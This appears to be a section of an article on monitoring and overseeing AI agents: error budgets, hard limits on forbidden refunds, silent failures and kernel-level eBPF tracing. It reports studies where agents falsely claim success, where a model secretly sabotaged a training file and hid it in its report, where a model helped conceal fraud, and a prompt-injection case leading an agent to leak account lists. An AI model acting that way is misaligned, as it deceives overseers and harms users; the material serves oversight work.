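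### Does it matter which failures use up the budget?

Even with better measurement, an error budget would count every failure equally, however serious. A 99% objective permits 1,000 bad runs a day, so the ten forbidden refunds use only 1% of the budget. A fall in one kind of failure can also hide a rise in another. Suppose the agent also makes 900 ordinary mistakes a day, and an update reduces these to 800 but raises the forbidden refunds to 100. Total failures fall from 910 to 900, so the agent uses slightly less of its budget despite making ten times as many forbidden refunds.

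*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a pooled error budget that counts policy breaches, cost overruns and actions based on invented facts alongside conventional failures. Operators give agents more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains and hand decisions back to people as it runs down.

Linking autonomy to the budget has an advantage over freezing releases. A freeze makes sense when most failures come from new code, but an agent can also start to fail because customers have discovered a trick, and it will go on failing during a freeze. With a pooled budget, however, the refund agent could earn more autonomy while making ten forbidden payments a day. The budget wouldn't stop those payments, but the framework by Telukunta and colleagues also includes human approval for high-consequence actions, which might stop some of them.

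Google's reliability engineers have found the same limit with ordinary software. In December 2024, Google wrote that error budgets had worked well for simple web services, but that some losses must never occur in its current products, which therefore need "error budgets of zero". Its examples are privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would still get a good average. In its tests of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on simulated customer-service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Language models judged the violations, so the counts include some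 grader error.

A narrower error budget is a partial remedy. Google recommends separate objectives for requests of different importance, such as those from paying and non-paying customers. If 5,000 of the shop's daily runs include a refund, a 99.9% objective for those runs would allow five forbidden refunds. Ten would breach it, which would at least bring the problem to someone's attention. But a $4,000 refund would count the same as a $4 one, and the shop would still be accepting up to five forbidden refunds a day.

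It is better to use error budgets for ordinary quality problems and absolute limits for forbidden actions. Unclear answers and slow service can share a budget. Software should try to block forbidden actions before they happen, and staff should investigate any that get through, even if there is only one that month. Setting the limit at zero means nobody can dismiss a breach as within budget, though it doesn't guarantee that there will be no breaches.

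This takes time, so the list of forbidden actions should be short. Human staff also make wrong refunds. A shop might sensibly leave late refunds under $10 in the ordinary error budget if investigating each one costs more than the refund. It could reserve the absolute limit for large refunds, duplicate refunds and payments to the wrong person.

### What an absolute limit requires

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a written contract that separates acceptable outcomes from fixed limits. Acceptable outcomes may include solving the problem, declining with a reason or passing the case to a person. A run passes only if it reaches an acceptable outcome and stays within the limits, so excellent service cannot make up for a forbidden action. Operators can keep the limits in a separate document with its own version number, which is useful when the limits change more often than the rest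 of the contract.

Software can block an action only if it can recognise that the action is forbidden before it happens. *SARC* (2026) therefore reserves "hard" constraints for rules that a program can decide from the current state and the proposed action, normally before the tool runs. Softer rules can wait until the action is under way or finished. The shop's possible rules differ a good deal in this respect:

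| Rule | Can a program decide before the payment? |
|---|---|
| No refund after 30 days, or after 60 for holiday purchases | Yes, if it can read the delivery date and the type of purchase |
| No second refund for the same item | Yes, if it can read the payment ledger |
| No more than three refunds per customer per day | Yes, if it keeps a count across separate runs |
| No late refund unless the item was faulty | Not reliably, because it depends on the customer's account or a photograph |
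| No refund to a customer who is abusing the policy | Not until somebody defines abuse |

The third rule would stop the customer who collects nine small refunds in an hour. It would also block a customer with a genuine reason to return four items, so the shop would need a way to make exceptions.

A policy may also require the agent to do something, and blocking forbidden actions doesn't ensure that it does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a confirmation that must follow every refund. After a refund, its monitoring program, ContrAgent, marks the confirmation as pending and prompts the agent to send it. If the session ends before the agent sends it, the program records a failure.

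Someone still has to turn the written policy into rules, and this can easily go wrong. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to convert customer-service policies for an airline and a retailer into rules that a program applies to each tool call. Many of the draft rules were unusable. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the user, including the two tools it needed for authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts.

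Those checks caught rules that couldn't work, but a rule that works can still be wrong. Yu and colleagues looked for wrong rules by applying the rule set to recordings of the agent working without restrictions. One rule from an earlier stage of development would have refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in runs that had completed their tasks correctly.

Once the corrected rules were in force, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed a record in the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The agent used a small open-weight model, so a stronger one would probably have broken fewer rules to begin with. The improvement was large, but 40 of the 582 retail calls still broke the policy, so the rules did not set an absolute limit.

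The airline's starting figure also depends on how one reads its policy. Without the rules, the violation rate was 66.3%, but a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation lowers it to 36.8% for exactly the same agent behaviour. A program can't determine which reading is right, so the airline would have to decide what it meant.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that this difficulty is general. A written policy and its machine-readable version should permit the same actions in every situation, but nobody can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests checking clause by clause that every relevant requirement has a rule and every rule is based on a requirement.

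The same paper warns that a rule built on a wrong assumption about the company's data may never match anything without causing an error, much like an alert that filters on a renamed telemetry field. If a month passed without a blocked refund, the staff might think the agent had behaved perfectly. They could check that the rule works by regularly submitting a test refund that it should block.

### When the same agent gets different results

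Run-to-run variation makes any threshold harder to apply. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 combinations of model, agent program and randomness setting ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because the hardware and software that run the model also introduce small differences. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

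The variation is larger on individual tasks than in the overall score. One of these agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, reports a similar gap. In three runs, one agent solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once and seven every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), scores on one business task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although every run began from the same state.

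Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The newer models were more accurate, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

This matters most when a company decides whether to release a new version. Suppose the shop tests each version on 500 requests and accepts it if no more than five fail. The test would by chance reject a version with a true failure rate of 1% about 38% of the time, and it would pass a version with a true failure rate of 2% about 7% of the time. Forbidden refunds are so rare that even a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of showing none.

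The large number of runs in live use makes a change in the failure rate easier to detect. If runs fail independently, an agent with a constant 1% failure rate will usually have between 940 and 1,060 bad runs a day, so a rise to 1,300 almost certainly means that something has changed. Forbidden refunds are much rarer, so their daily count varies more relative to its average. With an average of ten a day, chance alone will produce 15 or more on about one day in 12. Staff should investigate the 15 refunds, but the number alone isn't good evidence that the agent has got worse.

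A steady total of bad runs can also hide unequal treatment. An agent that fails 1% of the time on every kind of request has 1,000 bad runs a day. So does an agent that handles 98% of requests perfectly and fails half the time on the remaining 2%, but it gives 2,000 customers a day a 50% chance of a wrong result, and two people with the same complaint may get opposite answers. The shop can find these requests by repeating each test several times and counting the tests the agent passes every time.

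Variation also gives teams a reason to run an agent several times and keep the best result, which is risky if the score ignores how the agent got it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The results of a typical pairing varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from one another. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for instance by training on the file meant for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka got reliably better programs by first rejecting the rule-breaking runs and then choosing the best of three attempts.

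## Which failures leave a record that looks healthy?

Objectives and absolute limits work only if somebody notices that a run went wrong. As the $40 refund showed, a bad run can look normal in the trace, because a span records whether an operation raised an error but not whether the operation should have happened. In a silent failure, the agent does the wrong thing but the run ends without a technical error.

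Wang and colleagues describe a scheduling agent whose user wants to move a medical appointment but keep the old one until the agent confirms a new time. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then can't find a free slot, although every tool call returns a success code. They also describe an expenses agent that reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim, all in the usual order. But it misclassifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, so the company pays for it.

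To find such failures, someone has to compare the spans with other information, such as the user's instructions or the text of the receipt. The information they need depends on the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Example at the shop | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result, reported as success | The agent tells a customer it has paid a refund but never called the refund tool | The payment ledger |
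| Permitted tool, forbidden purpose | The agent pays $15 to end a conversation with an angry customer whose order was fine | A reason for each refund, with evidence that somebody can check |
| Missing step | The agent changes a delivery address without checking who is asking | A list of the steps that must come before each action |
| Harm that appears later | The agent refunds an item before the customer returns it, and the item never arrives | Warehouse records that include the run's identifier |
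| Harm spread across runs | 300 accounts each claim that one parcel arrived empty | A comparison across accounts |
| Missing or misleading reasons | The agent's reasoning mentions a damaged item, but it paid because of an instruction in the customer's message | Repeated tests with that instruction removed |

One run can fit several rows. The table covers only failures whose steps are in the trace, since unrecorded actions are a separate problem.

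### When the agent wrongly reports success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts how often agents claim to have done something they haven't. The main data were 9,876 runs from a test in which agents serve simulated customers and a program checks the final state of the database. In 616 of the 1,730 runs that failed (36%), the agent claimed success at the end. One airline agent told a customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either.

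These false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome. This checking may explain the difference, though the telecoms tasks differed in other ways. Advani identified the claims by searching for phrases such as "successfully", and a human reader agreed with 91.5% of the classifications in a sample of 200.

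A customer who never receives a promised refund will probably complain. The shop could find out sooner by having a program look for refund promises in the agent's messages and check each one against the ledger. Language models did badly in Advani's tests when asked to read a run and judge whether it had succeeded. The best one scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the models tended to judge a run successful if its closing message was confident. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

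Sometimes the agent does everything correctly, but a tool gives it a wrong result. Suppose the shop's order search returns at most 100 orders at a time, and the agent is counting a business customer's 240 orders. If it reads only the first page, it will report 100, and the record will show a successful search. A consistency check could compare the number of orders the agent received with the total stated in the search's reply.

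*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested checks of this kind. Without protection, agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of cases. When a check warned the agent that a result had failed, the agent still reported the number in 64.4% of runs. When the software around the agent withheld the suspect value, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. Detecting the fault was therefore much less useful when the agent could ignore the warning.

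Database queries can go wrong in a similar way. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it left out trial accounts, although the query it ran includes them. The query runs without an error and returns a plausible number. Someone has to read the query to find the mistake.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system in daily use. In one, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error message ended up in a store of notes. A language model used to find themes in the notes then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system sent the analysis to the user in a routine digest. In another failure, the agent wrote to a file that controlled the program it ran in, though it had no information about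 the file's role. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every message with a code that the program then removed. The user received nothing, although every component worked as its programmers had intended.

The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of them, while 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed, so these figures don't measure how often such checks succeed. They do suggest that someone should regularly read what an agent sends to its users.

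The checks can also fail silently. Wu found 67 checks that had passed every time for months without running any code, because the program looked for the code in the wrong field. During the 60-day failure of backups to an external disk, the diagnostic tools lacked permission to access the relevant files, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. Wu now deliberately breaks the system to confirm that each new check raises an alarm, and records "access denied" separately from an empty result.

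### Permitted tools and missing steps

An agent can also use a tool as designed but for a purpose nobody authorised. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in simulations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project that it had objected to. The team was about to train a model using a file of numbers that would remove certain concepts from the model. The agent, which was allowed to edit files, put a file of zeros where the training program would load it instead of the approved file.

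The training ran for three hours and ended without an error, but it removed nothing. The agent reported that the job had succeeded and didn't mention the change until the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved file.

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. One other model interfered secretly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario to find failures, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents do this in real use. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the situation might be a test.

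The training program could have detected the substitution simply by comparing a short fingerprint of the file it loaded with the fingerprint of the approved file.

The shop needs something similar for its refunds. A search for late refunds won't find the $15 refund that the agent paid to end an argument. The refund tool could require the agent to choose a reason from a list, such as "item damaged" or "parcel lost", and to attach evidence. The agent might choose a false reason, so a separate program or a person would have to check the evidence against the courier's records or the customer's photograph.

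Skipped steps are harder to search for because they produce no span, so staff need a list of the steps that should be there. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract such a list from an agent's instructions and then checks runs against it. It found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received a perfect score for their outcome. Many violations were minor. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. But in seven cases another model, o4-mini, changed a customer's account without the required identity check.

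Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, look for violations by comparing different parts of the transcript:

- the data the agent read, and the data it reported to the customer
- the company's policy, and what the agent told the customer about it
- the company's policy, and what the agent did
- what the agent said it had done, and the tools it called

They also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the test had counted as successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. These percentages are rough, because GPT-5 made most of the judgements and some of the test's tasks contained contradictions. The models in both studies are also old now, and Rabanser and colleagues found that newer ones break far fewer rules.

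Most of these comparisons need the text of the run. With only the default fields, the shop could still check the order of the tool calls and catch the scheduling agent that cancelled an appointment before confirming a new one.

### When the harm appears weeks later

Nobody can tell at the time whether some actions will cause harm. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs by agents from seven frameworks on security-related tasks and found 170 confirmed silent failures. An agent's code can pass its tests and still contain a security flaw. An attacker may find the flaw months later, while the record of the run still shows only successful steps.

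Suppose the shop gives customers 21 days to return an item after receiving a refund, and the agent starts trusting people who don't intend to return anything. If it pays 50 such refunds a day, it will have paid 1,050 before the first return is overdue. The staff could get an earlier warning by monitoring the share of refunds that the agent pays before the item arrives, though that share might also rise for an innocent reason, such as a postal strike.

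When the evidence does arrive, staff need to connect it to the right run. The warehouse can do this if the run's identifier is on the return label. A software company can record the identifier with each change an agent makes to its code. Both methods work only if the trace still exists when the evidence arrives.

### When the harm is spread across many runs

Suppose a group of fraudsters controls 300 accounts at the shop and, within one week, uses each account once to claim that a parcel arrived empty. Every refund is within the policy. Neither checking individual runs nor counting refunds per customer would reveal the fraud. If the shop pays 5,000 refunds a day, the extra 300 raise the weekly total by less than 1%.

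But if the shop usually gets 70 claims of empty parcels a week, it now has 370, more than five times as many. The staff would easily notice the increase if they were counting these claims, but they can't know in advance every category worth counting.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic developed to find such patterns in conversations with its Claude models. A language model first writes a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm groups the summaries with similar embeddings. Finally, a language model reads examples from each group, gives the group a title and description, and arranges related groups under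 broader headings.

Clio lets analysts look through groups of conversations without reading the conversations themselves. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In live use, it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, although the individual conversations didn't necessarily break any rules.

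Anthropic later applied a related method to agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can see what an account has been doing overall. This can reveal a click farm, for example, where each click on an advertisement looks harmless on its own. Monitoring vendors have also adopted automatic grouping. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, added it to its product in October 2025.

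Grouping works best when the bad runs resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary runs. It would probably put the 370 empty-parcel claims together, but the shop's ten forbidden refunds would end up among thousands of permitted ones because all are refund requests. If a summary leaves out the delivery date, it can't show that a refund was late. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few users, which could hide a small fraud.

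### The bugs that made Claude's answers worse

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The failure was hard to see in any single answer. Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, including Google's AI chips, known as TPUs.

| Bug | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
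| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug on TPU servers | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The postmortem gives a share of traffic only for the routing error, which initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic's earlier status notice, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), had described the share as "a small percentage".

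A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected. In practice, some users were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too.

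Some users complained in early August that the answers had got worse, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The reports were confusing because the bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, and many users had no problems.

Anthropic tested changes on benchmarks, checked safety and performance, looked at samples of output, and released changes to a small group first, but none of these safeguards revealed the decline the bugs caused. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing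 change.

Averaging can hide a bug like this. Suppose that 5% of answers are normally poor, but 15% are poor when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall share of poor answers rises from 5% to 5.08%. If 16% go there, it rises to 6.6%. The result of a 1,000-question test typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, so the test couldn't detect the smaller rise and might miss the larger one. If each record included the type of server, engineers could compare the 15% rate for misrouted requests with the 5% rate for the rest.

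Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and added a test for unexpected characters. It replaced the fast, approximate method of choosing likely words with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It promised to run these evaluations continuously on the live service and to provide better tools for investigating users' complaints without sacrificing their privacy.

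InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a developer, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and the decision to rely on more evaluations instead. His criticism seems fair for the routing error, because a program could have checked that short requests reached the intended servers, with no need to measure answer quality. The compiler bug would have been harder to test for, because it came and went depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were switched on.

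Anthropic had a similar problem again in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to its products, rather than to the servers that run the models, had made Claude Code worse:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
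- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its messages short. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them.

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. Once again, users found the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

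Anthropic now says that more of its staff will use the same version as the public, that it will test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, and that it will release changes more gradually if they might reduce the quality of the model's work. The evaluations it promised in 2025 didn't prevent the second episode, perhaps because they were meant to find server faults. Anthropic had chosen the lower reasoning setting deliberately, after its tests showed slightly worse results with much less delay, but it misjudged which of these its users cared about more.

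### How much does reasoning text reveal?

The deletion bug also made it harder for Claude to keep track of its own decisions, because it removed Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude normally receives this reasoning with each new request so that it can see why it made a change. Without it, Claude kept working but became forgetful and chose odd tools. The trace's default fields would still show an ordinary sequence of model and tool calls, but anyone who had recorded the full input to each call could see that the reasoning was missing.

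Even when everything works, an overseer often can't get the full reasoning, because some model providers withhold it or return a summary written by another model. A summary may be enough to follow the general plan, but it can leave out the one sentence that explains a forbidden action.

The full text can also be misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In Advani's data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length, made the most false claims of success. It claimed success in 79% of its failures, and its reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it.

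Even so, reasoning text can be useful. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a model to look for cheating in programming tasks. It found 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions. In the training simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini's reasoning included its plan to interfere "subtly", but its report to the team omitted the interference.

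In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. It had read the relevant records, but it never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. The researchers therefore treat reasoning text cautiously and also look at what information the model had, what else it could have done, and how it behaved in similar runs.

An admission in the reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose that four of the shop's ten forbidden refunds contain reasoning about applying the holiday rule to an ordinary purchase, and so do one in 10,000 permitted runs. A search for such reasoning would find about 14 runs a day, four of them forbidden. That is 29%, compared with 0.01% of all runs, so they are well worth reading. But the remaining runs would still contain six forbidden refunds, so the staff would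 be wrong to clear those runs because their reasoning looked fine.

The staff can test whether the holiday rule caused a particular refund by rerunning the case many times in a copy of the system that makes no real payments. If the agent pays in 18 of 20 runs with the rule in the policy and in one of 20 without it, the rule very probably caused the mistake, whether or not the agent mentioned it.

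## What does an agent do that its own telemetry never records?

The silent failures in the previous section left their steps in the trace. An agent can also act without leaving a span, because the instrumentation usually sits in the software that runs the agent and records only what passes through it. Anthropic's Agent SDK, for example, starts the Claude Code command-line program as a separate process. According to Anthropic, that program records a span around each model request and tool call, and the SDK produces no telemetry of its own. If a tool starts work elsewhere, something else has to record that work.

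### Where the trace stops

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a command line to prepare spreadsheets for business customers and a browser to file claims on a courier's website. Both tools let the agent do much more than the trace will record.

One command can start a script that opens hundreds of files and runs a dozen other programs. Claude Code passes along the trace's identifier, but those programs appear in the trace only if they have their own instrumentation and an address to send their spans to. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code doesn't pass on that address, so somebody has to supply it separately.

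An agent can schedule work that starts only after its run has ended and its trace has closed. If it schedules a nightly script, the operating system starts the script hours later. The trace would contain the scheduling command but no record of the script running.

An agent that works from screenshots in a browser may issue a tool call such as "click at 640, 410". The shop's staff would need the screenshot to know that the button there was "Submit claim". After the click, the page's own code contacts the courier's servers, where the shop has no instrumentation.

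If the courier uses its own agent to handle claims, the shop's trace ends when the message leaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping records coherent across organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among agents. But when two companies' agents write to each other directly, there may be no such layer. The shop would then depend on the courier to keep and share its own records.

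Even if both sides keep records, the link between them is lost when a program doesn't pass on the trace identifier. Claude Code sends it to Anthropic's API, but not to other companies that provide the model. If a company routes model requests through its own proxy server, Claude Code by default leaves the identifier out of those requests, because some proxies reject unfamiliar headers. It then leaves the identifier out of shell commands by default too. The spans still arrive, but in separate traces, so the shop's staff might not be able to match a payment to the conversation that led to it.

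The recording software can lose information too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of coding agents with a separate log of the messages between each agent and its model. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, or sent one with an invalid input, SWE-agent refused them and saved neither the calls nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The refused calls never ran, but an overseer might want to know what the agent had tried to do.

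### Watching from the operating system

A program can do little outside its own memory without the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, it has to make a request called a system call. eBPF is a Linux facility that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and run them whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a particular system call. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and use memory safely. Because eBPF runs in the kernel, nobody has to change the agent's code.

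Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used eBPF to connect an agent's conversation with its model to the agent's actions on the machine. Their system works in four steps:

1. It copies the conversation. The agent encrypts its messages before they leave the machine, so a recorder on the network would collect only scrambled data. AgentSight instead attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses, and copies each request just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. Replies often arrive in fragments, which it reassembles.
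2. It watches system calls, recording which programs start, which files they open and which servers they contact. A busy machine produces a huge number of these events. AgentSight therefore builds a family tree of processes, beginning with the agent, and keeps only the events that come from the agent or its descendants.
3. It joins the two records. To link an action to a model reply, it uses the family tree, the time between them (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and any file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both.
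4. It gives the combined record to another language model, which explains what seems to have happened and how confident it is that something is wrong.

Suppose the shop's model replies with a command to run `monthly_report.py`. Forty milliseconds later, a descendant of the agent's process starts that script and opens a file of customer addresses. AgentSight would link both events to the reply, but the agent's own trace would contain only the command.

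Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In the first, an agent had to download and build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command, read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the reviewing model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In the second, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same invalid inputs, and the reviewing model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents working together lost time waiting for one another to release files.

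The cases are useful demonstrations, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the reviewing model raises a false alarm. The shop would need that figure before relying on the alerts, because nearly all of its 100,000 daily runs contain no forbidden refund.

AgentSight's method of joining records also fails when an action happens long after the reply that caused it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compromised agent that schedules a script and then exits. An hour later the operating system runs the script, which connects to an attacker's computer. AgentSight can't link the script to the agent because the script isn't a descendant of the agent's process and runs long after the half-second window has closed.

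AgentLoupe, their own eBPF tool, numbers each exchange with the model and uses that number to track the agent's resulting activity on the machine. When the agent writes a file, the tool associates the number with that file, and any process that later opens the file inherits it. In tests, this connected the scheduled script to the exchange that had produced it, and traced a harmful command in one session to an instructions file that an earlier session had changed.

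However, the numbers can spread too far. If an agent adds one line to a file that every program on the machine reads, all of those programs might inherit the agent's number. AgentLoupe limits this, for instance by assigning a new number to each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones.

Both tools slow the agent down a little. The two teams measured the extra time on similar tasks with Claude Code:

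| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues' test | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues' test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight slowed agents by an average of 2.9% in both tests. The figures for single tasks are less certain, because the teams ran each task only three or five times and an agent may make more model calls in some runs than in others. In one comparison, AgentLoupe without its numbering appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster. A 2.9% slowdown would have added about 0.3 seconds to the forbidden refund, which took 9.1 seconds, and no customer would notice the difference.

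### OpenTelemetry's version

AgentSight and AgentLoupe are research systems, but companies can now use eBPF through OpenTelemetry. On 30 October, OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI), which began as Beyla, a project that Grafana Labs donated. OBI produces spans and metrics for programs that are already running, without changes to their code. It handles encrypted traffic much as AgentSight does, by attaching to the encryption library, as TechTarget explains.

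OpenTelemetry lists support for model services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, for MCP calls, and for many databases. If the shop's developers had forgotten to instrument the payment server, OBI could supply a span for the refund call, provided the server ran on one of the shop's own Linux machines.

OBI has a different purpose from AgentSight. Its documented features cover network requests, databases and performance, but don't include recording which local files an agent opens or which programs it starts. It also can't detect facts that exist only inside an application, so the shop's developers would still have to add the number of days since delivery and the policy version themselves. Some field names could still change after version 1.0.0, because OpenTelemetry promises compatibility only for the telemetry it has marked as stable.

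### What the operating system cannot show

An eBPF recorder covers one machine, so it misses anything a remote service does but doesn't report back. When the agent files a claim on the courier's website, the recorder can copy the request and the reply "claim received", but these don't show whether the courier registered the claim.

Some agents don't run on a machine that the customer controls. If the shop used Anthropic's Managed Agents, the agent would run on Anthropic's servers, and the shop would have no kernel to watch. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unapproved agents on employees' computers, treats agents that run entirely in the cloud as out of reach of software on those computers. It says the same of agents inside virtual machines and containers, which are isolated environments within a computer. (On a Linux server, containers share the host's kernel, so eBPF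 can usually watch them from there.)

A company can also study the size and timing of encrypted messages on its network. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a method that identified which agent had produced a stretch of traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866 (1 is perfect, and misses and false alarms both lower it). The method might reveal that somebody is using an unapproved agent, but it doesn't identify the user or the program, or show whether a refund was allowed.

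An eBPF recorder that copies model traffic also brings back the privacy problem of recording text, because it collects customers' messages even if the developers have left text capture off in the agent's own instrumentation. It also needs powerful permissions on the machine, so the shop would have to control access to the recorder at least as carefully as access to the conversations.

### When nothing arrives

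An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the data stopped arriving. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes how a transfer between two services can drop events while every service stays available and error rates remain low. Similarly, OBI has a known problem where an application's metrics can stay missing after its Kubernetes pod (a group of containers that run together) restarts, until someone restarts OBI too.

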